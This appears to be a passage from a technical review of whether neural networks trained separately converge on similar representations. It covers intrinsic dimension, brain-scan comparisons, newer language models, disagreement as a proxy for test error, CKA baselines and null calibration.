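The formula relies on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points fill $d$ dimensions evenly, the number within a given distance grows as the $d$-th power of that distance. Then $(r_K/r_j)^d\approx K/j$, so $\ln r_K-\ln r_j\approx\frac{1}{d}\ln(K/j)$. For large $K$, the average of $\ln(K/j)$ over all $j$ is close to 1, so the average of the right-hand side is about $1/d$ and $\hat d$ is about $d$. The researchers averaged the estimates over all points. The estimate describes a point's immediate surroundings when $K$ is small and the broader layout when $K$ is large.

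Models with a lower local dimension were more accurate and agreed more, both with one another and with the reference. The correlations were strongest at small $K$, but weakened and sometimes changed sign at large $K$. To rule out an effect of sample size, the researchers also estimated dimension from 1,000 neighbouring points and from 1,000 points drawn at random from the whole dataset. The correlations were stable for the neighbouring points but weaker and less consistent for the random ones. Two other estimators gave the same pattern.

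An earlier paper, *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, reports that common regularisation methods, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, lower the dimension of the last layer's activations, and that this strongly affects generalisation.

Dimension explains agreement less well. The average dimension did not differ systematically between architecture families, although models from different families agreed much less than models from the same one. A low dimension also doesn't determine where a network places each input. In an example from the first section, two networks used the same six positions but swapped two pairs of inputs, so any estimate of dimension is the same for both. Yet one network's representation predicts only a quarter of the variance in the other's. Dimension may also be another effect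 of model size, since its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was −0.76.

### The same models and the human brain

Yu and colleagues also compared their models with brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people looked at thousands of photographs. They used the same kind of regression to predict the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, from a model's representation. In the extrastriate body area, a part of the visual cortex that responds strongly to pictures of bodies, the median model reached about 60% of the highest score that the noise in the scans allows.

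In all eight people, models that predicted this area better were more accurate and agreed more with the reference model. The link with accuracy was weaker in earlier stages of visual processing, and it was not significant in V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Model size may be a cause here too, because the logarithm of the parameter count correlated at 0.62 with the brain scores.

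The relation with accuracy was less clear outside the ConvNeXts. All 20 ResNets explained between 20% and 23% of the variance in the body area, too narrow a range to show much of a relation. Among the ResMLPs, the training method mattered more than depth. A 24-layer model explained 23% when trained without labels but 17% when trained on ImageNet labels, and a 36-layer model trained on those labels explained 18%.

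In language and speech models, dimension has the opposite relation to brain scores. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predict brain recordings better, and that fine-tuning a model to predict those recordings raises its dimension. The two findings may be compatible, because this paper compared layers and Yu and colleagues compared whole models. But low dimension is evidently not a general sign of brain-like representations.

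### Newer language models

If agreement with vision models really rises with a language model's ability, the trend should continue in models released after the original study. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 36 newer language models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line to the 19 original models and used it to predict each newer model's agreement with DINOv2 from its benchmark score. They judged the predictions by

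$$R^2_{\mathrm{new}}=1-\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2},$$

where $a_i$ is a newer model's measured agreement, $\hat a_i$ is the prediction and $\bar a$ is the average over the newer models. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A negative value means that the line did worse than guessing the average for every model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | $R^2$, original models | $R^2_{\mathrm{new}}$, newer models |
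|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The old trend partly held for newer models on HellaSwag and Wikitext, the two tests closest to what language models do in pretraining. On the other four tests, newer models scored higher without agreeing more with DINOv2. Even the partial trend disappeared when Koepke and colleagues measured agreement with CKA, or with a rank correlation between the two models' tables of distances. It also disappeared when they tested only models with no training after pretraining, so instruction tuning and similar steps don't explain why the trend failed. Agreement levelled off against all four sizes of DINOv2, though Koepke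 and colleagues note that a fixed vision model can itself limit how high agreement goes.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that poor captions were hiding the trend. Wikipedia captions are often short, and many describe little of what is in the picture. The researchers compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, again using 10 neighbours among 1,024 image-caption pairs. With Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a language model's agreement with DINOv3 and its MMLU accuracy was 0.46. With short machine-written captions for the CC3M collection, it was 0.26, which could easily be chance. With the long, careful descriptions that people wrote for the DOCCI photographs, it was 0.66.

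Caption length does not seem to be the reason. After a language model cut the DOCCI descriptions to about a tenth of their length, the correlation with MMLU was still 0.59. Agreement on the full descriptions correlated at 0.73 with ARC accuracy but had no significant relation to GSM8K.

These results use the best-matching pair of layers, which could favour deep models because they have more layers to choose from. Gröger and colleagues designed their null calibration to correct for such effects, and applying it did not change the DOCCI correlations with MMLU and ARC. The small number of models is a bigger weakness. With 21 models, a 95% interval for the correlation with MMLU runs from about 0.04 to 0.74 on Wikipedia captions and from about 0.32 to 0.85 on DOCCI. Even these intervals assume that models from the same family are independent.

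The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a line fitted to older models can fail to predict agreement for new ones even when a correlation persists among the new ones. For example, if the line predicts agreement of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 for three new models and the measured values are 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16, the predictions and measurements correlate perfectly, but $R^2_{\mathrm{new}}$ is about −74 because every prediction is too high. A collection of models can also show a positive correlation overall if agreement rises among the weak models and then levels off. Herbst and colleagues included old models such as BLOOMZ alongside newer ones, so their correlations don't rule out a plateau among the best models.

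Koepke and colleagues' data therefore show that the original trend does not extend to newer models on Wikipedia captions. Herbst and colleagues' data show that better models still tend to agree more with a vision model when the captions are good, at least across a mixture of weak and strong models. A comparison of many strong models, with no weak ones included, on good captions would settle the matter.

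Mathematics is the clearest exception in both studies. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC draw on knowledge about the world that images also contain, while GSM8K depends more on reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Recent training methods may also have raised mathematics scores without much changing how models represent captions.

### Broad categories and fine detail

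For a fixed number of neighbours, the nearest-neighbour score depends on finer detail as the set of images grows. In a set of 1,024, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a set of millions, a vision model may match the photograph to a car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to a caption about a car of the same make.

Koepke and colleagues measured this effect with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. With ten neighbours, the score was 0.135 in a set of 1,024 pairs and 0.008 in a set of 15 million. The lower score is still far above the chance level of less than one in a million, but it means that an image and its caption shared, on average, one neighbour in every 125.

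Scores do not always collapse like this as the set grows. Scores between two language models, or between two vision models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The score between images and captions also stayed stable when the researchers kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the set. The original experiment used ten neighbours in a set of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it measured agreement on broad categories.

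The trend with ability also depends on how many neighbours are compared. In a set of one million pairs, stronger language models did not clearly agree more with vision models at ten neighbours, but the advantage returned at 10,000. If better language models do agree more with vision models, it is about which things are broadly alike.

Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models using ImageNet photographs and detailed captions written by a language model. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by a rank correlation of all the pairwise distances. The rank correlation was 0.75 when they kept only the three main directions of variation in each representation, and 0.55 when they kept all directions. Models of the same kind agreed on the remaining directions, so those directions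 were not just noise. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100–250 words.

The nearest-neighbour score has its own flaw, because it assumes that each image has its own caption. When Koepke and colleagues gave each caption up to 12 generated images, the score at ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. An image's nearest neighbours were now mostly other images for the same caption, which the score counts as disagreement. They treat this drop as a fault in the test, unlike the drop in larger sets.

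Herbst and colleagues found that, with good captions, DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored above 0.3 with language models built to represent whole texts. CLIP's image and text halves scored only 0.29 on DOCCI, even though its developers had trained them to match. Two models of the same kind score around 0.5. The 0.16 in the original experiment was therefore low partly because of the captions, but even with better captions, vision and language models agree less than two models of the same kind.

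### Benchmark accuracy and test error

Most of these studies measure benchmark scores rather than test error. Two language models can differ on MMLU because one trained on more text about the subjects it covers, even if both generalise equally well from their training data. VTAB measures how useful a representation is for new tasks. ImageNet accuracy comes closer to test error, but Yu and colleagues' models had different pretraining data, so differences in accuracy partly reflect what the models learned in pretraining.

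Model size is an even less direct measure of how well a model generalises. In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues compared models on images and spectra from several telescopes and surveys, and found that agreement generally rises with model capacity. This extends the pattern to astronomy, but larger models need not have lower error.

Comparisons within one family of models avoid some of these problems. The Pythia language models share a training dataset and differ mainly in size, and the larger ones generally predict text better. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) used linear CKA to measure how well 16 language models, including the Pythia models, agreed with DINOv2 on 3,200 photographs and 5,000 video clips, each with several captions. In both datasets, larger Pythia models agreed less with DINOv2 when the comparison used a single caption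 per scene.

Kutlu traces much of this decline to the captions. Different people describe the same scene in different words, and a language model's representation changes with the wording. He separates the two effects with

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{observed}}=\mathrm{CKA}^{*}\,A_x\,A_y,\qquad A=\frac{\lVert B\rVert_F}{\lVert B+W/r\rVert_F}.$$

Here $\mathrm{CKA}^{*}$ is the agreement we would measure after averaging over infinitely many captions and views of each scene, and $A_x$ and $A_y$ are the reliabilities of the visual and text representations. $B$ is the covariance, across scenes, of the part of a representation that all captions of a scene share. $W$ is the covariance of the part that varies between captions, and $r$ is the number of captions averaged. The same formula applies to different views of a video clip. If wording strongly affects the representation, $W$ is large and $A$ is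 well below 1, so measured agreement is low even if the two models arrange the scenes similarly.

The correction can change which model ranks higher. On single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters agreed with DINOv2 more than any of the language models with 7 billion parameters did, but on the video clips it agreed less than the Pythia models after correction. Within the Pythia family, agreement declined with size largely because text reliability fell, and Kutlu found that the direction of the corrected trend depended on the dataset.

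## Why would good generalisation make networks agree?

Shared training data, similar size and membership in the same model family could explain much of the agreement among pretrained models. But there is also a direct argument that accurate networks have to agree. Its first step is that low error makes two networks' outputs similar, because both give the same right answers. Its second is that similar outputs make their hidden layers similar. The first step doesn't hold in reverse, since two networks can give similar outputs that are wrong. The second needs an extra assumption about which network training produces when several compute the same function.

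### Two accurate classifiers cannot disagree much

Suppose two classifiers have error rates $a$ and $b$. If they give different labels to an input, at least one of them must be wrong, so the share of inputs on which they disagree, $d$, satisfies

$$\lvert a-b\rvert\ \le\ d\ \le\ a+b.$$

Two networks with 5% error disagree on at most 10% of inputs, while two with 40% error can disagree on up to 80%. But agreement doesn't imply low error, because two networks with 40% error might make the same mistakes and never disagree.

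The upper limit is of little help in ranking good networks. Two networks with 5% error each can disagree on 0 to 10% of inputs, and two with 10% error each can disagree on 0 to 20%, so the worse pair may well agree more. The lower limit is more useful if we already know one network's error. If a reference network has 5% error and another network disagrees with it on 3% of inputs, the other's error must be between 2% and 8%. But measuring the reference network's error requires labels.

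### Agreement registers variance and misses bias

For networks that output numbers, we can work out exactly which part of the error agreement reflects. Suppose we train the same network many times, changing only what is random in training. For a given input, let $f$ and $f'$ be the outputs of two independent runs, $B$ the gap between the average output and the true value, $V$ the variance of the outputs around their average, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the target $y$. Then

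$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-f')^2\big]=2V,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big]=\sigma^2+B^2+V.$$

Both runs vary around the same average, so subtracting one output from the other cancels the average and the bias along with it. Disagreement therefore depends only on variance, while error also includes squared bias and noise. With no noise, two groups of networks could look like this:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Test error | Squared disagreement |
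|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Group B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The networks in group A disagree with each other a third as much as those in group B, but have higher error. Group A's networks might all be too small to learn some pattern, or might all recognise cows by the grass behind them. Group B's networks might be flexible and each pick up different accidental details.

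Agreement can still track error if variance makes up most of the error, or if bias and variance rise and fall together. Variance dominates the error of networks that memorise random labels. The memorising networks that Attri and Guth trained picked among ten labels at random on test images, so two of them should disagree on about 90% of those images, and each is wrong on about 90%. Comparing memorising networks with generalising ones is therefore an unusually favourable test of whether agreement tracks error.

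If the two networks have different architectures, their average outputs can differ too. The expected squared disagreement is then the sum of their variances plus the squared difference between their averages. Any bias the two architectures share still cancels, and models trained on much the same photographs or web text probably share a lot of it.

Which errors count as bias also depends on what varies between runs. If every run uses the same training set, chance features of that set can cause the same error in all of them, and that error counts as bias. Networks trained on separate data should therefore disagree more than networks that differ only in their random seeds.

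### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

In practice, disagreement can be surprisingly close to test error. In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as each is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this nearly holds even when both networks train on the same data. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured how often pairs gave different labels to test images:

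| What differs between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the training data | 0.335 | 0.302 |
| Training data | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| Training data and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 |

The bound alone allows any disagreement from 0 to about 0.67. As expected, pairs that shared their training data disagreed somewhat less. The method needs new images but not their labels.

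Disagreement also correlated with the smaller differences in error that come from changing settings such as width, depth and batch size, with $R^2$ generally above 0.85. When the researchers looked only at networks trained with data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), or only at those trained without it, $R^2$ fell to around 0.7, so some of the correlation came from the difference between those two groups.

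Jiang and colleagues attribute the match to calibration. They treat the networks from many runs as an ensemble that gives each class a probability equal to the share of networks voting for it. In a calibrated ensemble, a class that gets 70% of the votes, for example, is correct 70% of the time.

A task with two classes shows why calibration makes disagreement equal error. On inputs for which a share $q$ of the networks vote for class 0, two networks picked at random disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the ensemble is calibrated, a share $q$ of these inputs belong to class 0, so the true labels are distributed like the votes of one more network. A random network gets the class 0 inputs wrong with probability $1-q$ and the others wrong with probability $q$. Its expected error rate is therefore $q(1-q)+(1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate.

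This fits the bias and variance formulas. Disagreement, $2V$, equals error only if $V=\sigma^2+B^2$, and with two classes, calibration makes the two sides of this condition equal on average. Group A doesn't meet the condition because its squared bias is five times its variance, so its networks confidently make the same mistakes.

The equality holds on average over runs. Jiang and colleagues proved that the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a measure of the ensemble's calibration error. In the experiment that varied only the starting weights, the ensemble of 100 networks had a calibration error of 0.098, and the gap was 0.030. The theory doesn't explain why training should produce calibrated ensembles, or why a single pair of networks gives a good estimate of error even though an ensemble of two is badly calibrated.

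Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a shorter proof but object that the method is circular. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and with labels one could simply measure the error. One also cannot assume that calibration carries over to new data. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the ensemble was less well calibrated on images where its members disagreed more. Calibration was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes, so the guarantee is weaker when disagreement is high or the data is new, which is when it would be most useful.

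Disagreement is still informative when calibration fails. In Kirsch and Gal's experiment, error rose almost linearly with disagreement. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting performance on unfamiliar data, reports that agreement ranked models almost perfectly on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, with a rank correlation of 0.979. The rank correlation was lower, at 0.926, on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, even though calibration was much better there. Disagreement can rank models as long as it rises with error, even if the two are not equal.

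The equality sometimes fails when networks are tested on pictures in a different style from their training pictures. Jiang and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet roughly satisfied it for most pairs of styles, but not when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

These results are good evidence that agreement can predict error, but the agreement is between the outputs of networks trained with the same procedure, not between their hidden layers.

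### From outputs to hidden layers

Low error makes outputs similar, but a network's outputs do not determine its hidden layers. Inference in the other direction, from hidden layers to outputs, is on firmer ground. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, studied stitching, in which a linear map feeds one network's hidden layer into the later layers of another. They proved that the stitched network's error is at most

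$$R_2+\kappa^2 A+2\kappa\sqrt{A\,R_2}.$$

Here $R_2$ is the second network's mean squared error. $A$ is the mean squared error left when the best linear map predicts the second network's representation from the first's, so it is low when linear predictivity is high. $\kappa$ limits how much the second network's later layers can magnify a change in their input. The error bound also applies to the lowest error the first network can reach, if its later layers can compute the linear map followed by the second network's later layers.

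If $R_2=0.10$, $\kappa=1$ and $A=0.01$, the limit is about 0.17. If $A=0$, the limit is $R_2$ itself, however large that is. Like $\lvert a-b\rvert\le d$ for classifiers, the theorem implies that networks that agree have similar errors, but not that those errors are low.

To explain why networks' hidden layers would agree, and not just their outputs, we need a reason for training to produce similar representations. Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that could narrow the range of representations it produces.

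One possible reason is that fewer representations can serve a hundred tasks than ten, which leaves fewer available to general-purpose models. Training on more data and tasks should also improve generalisation, so it could explain why generalisation and alignment rise together. But the representations that remain aren't necessarily more alike. If a simple linear readout can perform each task from a representation, a linear readout can also do so after any invertible linear transformation of it, yet that transformation may greatly lower the CKA score. Huh and colleagues also limit the argument to general-purpose systems, because a program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

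A second proposed cause is capacity. If there is one best representation, larger networks are more likely to approximate it, while smaller ones may learn different substitutes. This would explain why larger networks tend to be more accurate and to agree more with each other. But it assumes that one representation is best, which is much of what the hypothesis is meant to establish.

The remaining cause is a preference for simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training favours simple ones, partly through explicit penalties such as weight decay, which keeps weights small. Huh and colleagues suggest that this preference grows stronger as networks get larger. A shared preference should reduce the variance between runs, but it doesn't ensure that the simple solution is right. Networks that all learn the simple rule "grass means cow" will agree and share the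 same bias, as in group A.

For contrastive learners, the training objective itself can determine how the representation arranges inputs. These networks learn which observations tend to occur together, and they judge this from the inner product of the two representations. Huh and colleagues show that an ideal learner of this kind satisfies

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}+c,$$

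where $P(a\mid b)$ is the probability of finding observation $a$ near observation $b$, $P(a)$ is the overall probability of $a$, and $c$ is a constant. The first term on the right depends only on the data, so two ideal learners would have the same similarity matrix up to a constant. To extend this to images and text, Huh and colleagues assume that both record events without losing any information, which real pictures and captions don't do. The result also depends on the objective. In a simplified model in *From Plato to Aristotle*, learners with two different contrastive objectives agree on the order of the distances between inputs but not on the distances themselves.

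The amount of training data is another possible common cause. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* models a representation as a combination of attributes that every model encodes, differences specific to each model, and noise from limited data. More data reduces the noise, which should raise both agreement and accuracy. Language models and text-embedding models did agree more on common English words than on rare ones, and the noise seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error would. But sampling error is a form of variance, and more of the same data would not make models disagree about a falsehood they had all learned from it.

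### Flat minima

Training ends near a minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. It is flat if small changes barely increase the training loss. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes the common hypothesis that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates weights using small random batches of examples, tends to find flat minima, and that these generalise better. According to *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021), simplified networks have many narrow minima that generalise poorly and far fewer wide, or flat, ones that generalise well. If training tends to reach these few good minima, there are fewer minima where separately trained networks are likely to end up.

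Flatness also constrains hidden layers. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2020) studies linear networks, in which every layer only takes weighted sums. It proves that at the flattest minima no layer amplifies the signal much more than the next, and that consecutive layers share a direction that carries only the signal the network amplifies most. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) links flat minima to weights that store little information, and links such weights to representations that ignore irrelevant variation. But two networks can have these properties and still arrange their inputs differently.

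A more basic objection, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* attributes to Dinh and colleagues, is that common measures of flatness can change even when the network's function doesn't, for example when a ReLU neuron's weights are rescaled. Flatness measured this way can't by itself explain why one function generalises better than another. It could still influence which of many equivalent networks training reaches, and so affect agreement without affecting test error.

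### Agreement produced by training itself

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, analysed a case in which training does choose among equivalent networks. They studied networks of the form

$$f(x)=M_{\mathrm{out}}\,W_D\cdots W_1\,M_{\mathrm{in}}\,x.$$

Training adjusts the weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_D$, while the invertible matrices $M_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $M_{\mathrm{out}}$ stay fixed and stand for the rest of the network. Two such networks can differ in width, depth, starting weights and fixed matrices, and their inputs can be different invertible linear transformations of the same data. Because each layer can undo a transformation of the previous layer, almost all minima have unaligned representations.

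SGD does not treat these minima equally. With a small step size $\eta$, it approximately minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\nabla\ell$ is its gradient, which records how the loss responds to each weight. The second term penalises large gradients, and its size differs between networks that compute the same function.

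Suppose we multiply a neuron's incoming weights by $e^{\lambda}$ and divide its outgoing weights by the same amount. If the expected squared gradients were $G_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $G_{\mathrm{out}}$, that neuron's share of the penalty becomes

$$e^{-2\lambda}G_{\mathrm{in}}+e^{2\lambda}G_{\mathrm{out}},$$

which is smallest when $e^{4\lambda}=G_{\mathrm{in}}/G_{\mathrm{out}}$. The output is the same for every $\lambda$, but the penalty selects one value. Ziyin and Chuang extend this argument to mixtures of neurons and show that only one arrangement of the inputs remains, up to rotation and scale. Every hidden layer of one network is then perfectly aligned with every hidden layer of the other.

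All the minima in this proof compute the same function, so they have the same test error. Agreement can therefore go from low to perfect with no improvement in generalisation. The proof also works for any linear rule from inputs to targets, so two networks trained on a rule that fails in new conditions would agree as perfectly as two trained on a rule that holds. If training can produce agreement whatever the task, agreement need not be a sign of good generalisation.

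Ziyin and Chuang point out that their mechanism matches none of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed. The mechanism doesn't require flat minima, because the aligned solution can be arbitrarily sharp when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

The perfect alignment is fragile. If a little weight decay replaces the gradient penalty, the hidden layers depend on which version of the inputs each network received. If the training steps are infinitely small, the layers depend on the starting weights. In both cases the networks can still compute the same function, so details of training can change how much networks agree without changing their error. This resembles the 2018 finding that networks of similar accuracy clustered by learning rate.

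It isn't clear how much of this applies to ordinary networks, which are not linear. The proof also requires the errors that remain after training to be independent of the inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* reaches the related conclusion that, in linear autoencoders (networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs), the training procedure determines whether distances in the representation match across runs. But several of its predictions failed for networks that did not meet its theorems' assumptions.

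The 2018 experiment with random labels also suggests that training alone does not produce agreement, since the later layers of networks that memorised the same labels remained dissimilar. This is consistent with the linear theory because the networks in that theory compute the same function on every input, while memorising networks match only on their training images. Training may align hidden layers mainly when networks compute similar functions, including functions that make the same mistakes.

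## Can networks score as highly similar and still generalise badly?

Two networks can get a high similarity score and still do badly on new data for two reasons. The score may be inflated, reflecting the networks' size or the choice of test images more than anything they have both learned. Or the networks may have learned much the same representation, but a poor one. Shared bias could in principle cause this, but a high score is not evidence of it until we have ruled out inflation.

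### Unrelated networks do not score zero

CKA is above zero even for representations that have nothing to do with each other. Its numerator adds up the squared covariance between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. For independent representations each true covariance is zero, but an estimate from a finite number of inputs misses zero by a random amount, and squaring makes every miss positive. Gröger and colleagues show that for $d_x$ and $d_y$ uncorrelated neurons of unit variance, measured on $n$ inputs, the expected sum is

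$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

where $C$ is the table of estimated covariances. After CKA's normalisation, this leaves a baseline that grows roughly as width divided by the number of inputs.

*From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average over all ways of shuffling the inputs of one network:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1},\qquad D=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

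Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along a representation's $i$-th main direction, and $D$ is its effective number of directions. If the variance is equal along 100 directions, $D$ is 100, and if nearly all of it is along one direction, $D$ is close to 1. Two unrelated representations with $D=100$ would have an average similarity score of about 0.10 on 1,024 inputs. For pure noise, this baseline is about 0.5 with as many neurons as inputs and about 0.89 with eight neurons per input. Real representations have lower baselines because they have far fewer effective directions than neurons, but wider models still tend to have higher baselines.

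Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, raised CKA to its maximum on independent random data by changing only the ratio of inputs to neurons. When they shuffled real neural data, the score barely changed. Only a debiased version of CKA, which averages zero for unrelated data, identified the responses that the stimuli had caused.

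The nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem, because its chance level doesn't depend on width and researchers can use the same $k$ for every model.

Depth also inflates scores because many studies report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues show that, for unrelated representations, the expected maximum over $M$ layer pairs exceeds the average by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log M}$. Going from 144 pairs to 2,304 therefore raises the limit on this excess by only about a quarter. But deep models are usually wide as well, so the score for each pair also starts from a higher baseline.

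### Correcting the score by shuffling

Null calibration handles both problems because shuffling the inputs of one network breaks only the pairing and leaves each representation's width and geometry unchanged. Gröger and colleagues shuffle and rescore, typically 200 times, and take as their threshold $\tau$ roughly the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

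With a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20, and a raw score of 0.20 becomes 0. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffle has to apply to all layers at once, and the maximum has to be recalculated each time. In simulations with unrelated layers, correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave deeper models higher scores.

The researchers applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the 1,024 images and captions from the original study by Huh and colleagues. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. A form of CKA that counts only very close inputs showed no alignment after calibration, so the models matched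 in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs were. Video and language models gave a similar result.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships" rather than a common overall geometry. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker but not negligible. However, much of the raw CKA trend came from network size. The trend in shared neighbours did not, but it concerns broad categories and has mostly failed to extend to newer language models.

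### The dispute over what survives

Two papers from autumn 2026 challenge this conclusion in different ways. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that the comparison changes two things at once, because the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two, the paper builds a global measure that ignores distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that the two trees share. This overlap also survived calibration and generally rose with model capacity.

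They then made both measures sensitive to distance by giving each shared link a weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log d_X-\log d_Y\rvert}{t}\right),$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the rescaled lengths of the link in the two networks and a smaller $t$ is stricter. As $t$ shrank, the trend with capacity flattened for local and global measures alike. The strictest setting is very strict, though. At $t=0.0001$, lengths that differ by a tenth of a percent get a weight of less than 0.0001, and hardly any two networks could pass.

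*From Plato to Aristotle*, published in October, accepts neither account in full. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. Spanning-tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as the nearest-neighbour score at $k=1$. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but how this changed with model size was unclear.

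The October paper also traces the loss of the CKA trend partly to the way calibration treats the maximum over layers. The threshold follows the layers with the highest chance baseline, which need not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model has a maximum of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.35 and 0.20. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.19. The researchers measured the rank correlation between CKA and size in four families of language models, averaged over 17 vision models:

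| Family | Parameters | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right, though LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each have only three sizes.

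A less noticed but more worrying result in the same paper is that even the trend in shared neighbours, which calibration doesn't change, can depend on a routine step in preparing the data. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before scaling each representation to length one. Without the clipping, the middle-layer trends in BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the nearest-neighbour score. Shuffling can't show which trend is right, because both versions of the representation are legitimate.

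### Agreement on categories

Calibration removes agreement that arises by chance, but not real agreement on easy distinctions, such as separating dogs from cars. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that CKA mostly measures this easy agreement when the images come from many categories.

In this argument, a representation is the sum $X=M+W$, where each row of $M$ is the average representation of the corresponding image's category and $W$ contains each image's difference from that average. With many well-separated categories, $M$ dominates the similarity matrix. If there is only one category, every row of $M$ is the same, so subtracting the mean removes $M$ and leaves only $W$.

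The effect can be very strong because CKA effectively squares the variance along each direction. Suppose two networks each represent 1,000 images from ten categories. In both, half of the variance separates the categories and is spread equally over nine directions, which match perfectly between the networks. The other half is variance within categories, spread evenly over 500 directions, and is unrelated between the networks. The category part contributes $9\times(0.5/9)^2\approx0.028$ to the normalisation, and the rest contributes $500\times(0.5/500)^2=0.0005$. CKA is about 0.99, although half of each network's variance is unrelated to the other's.

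*Dogs aren't Cars* draws on winning entries to both tracks of the Re-Align Challenge, a 2026 competition on representational alignment. One track asked entrants to choose the 20 models, out of 141 vision models, with the highest average CKA. *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* describes the winning entry. The entrants expected vision Transformers to agree most, but an all-Transformer set scored only 0.49 and 0.39 on two sets of practice images. Their search instead selected small convolutional and mobile networks, which scored 0.68 and 0.65 on the practice images. On the competition's hidden images, these networks scored 0.759, compared with a baseline of 0.556.

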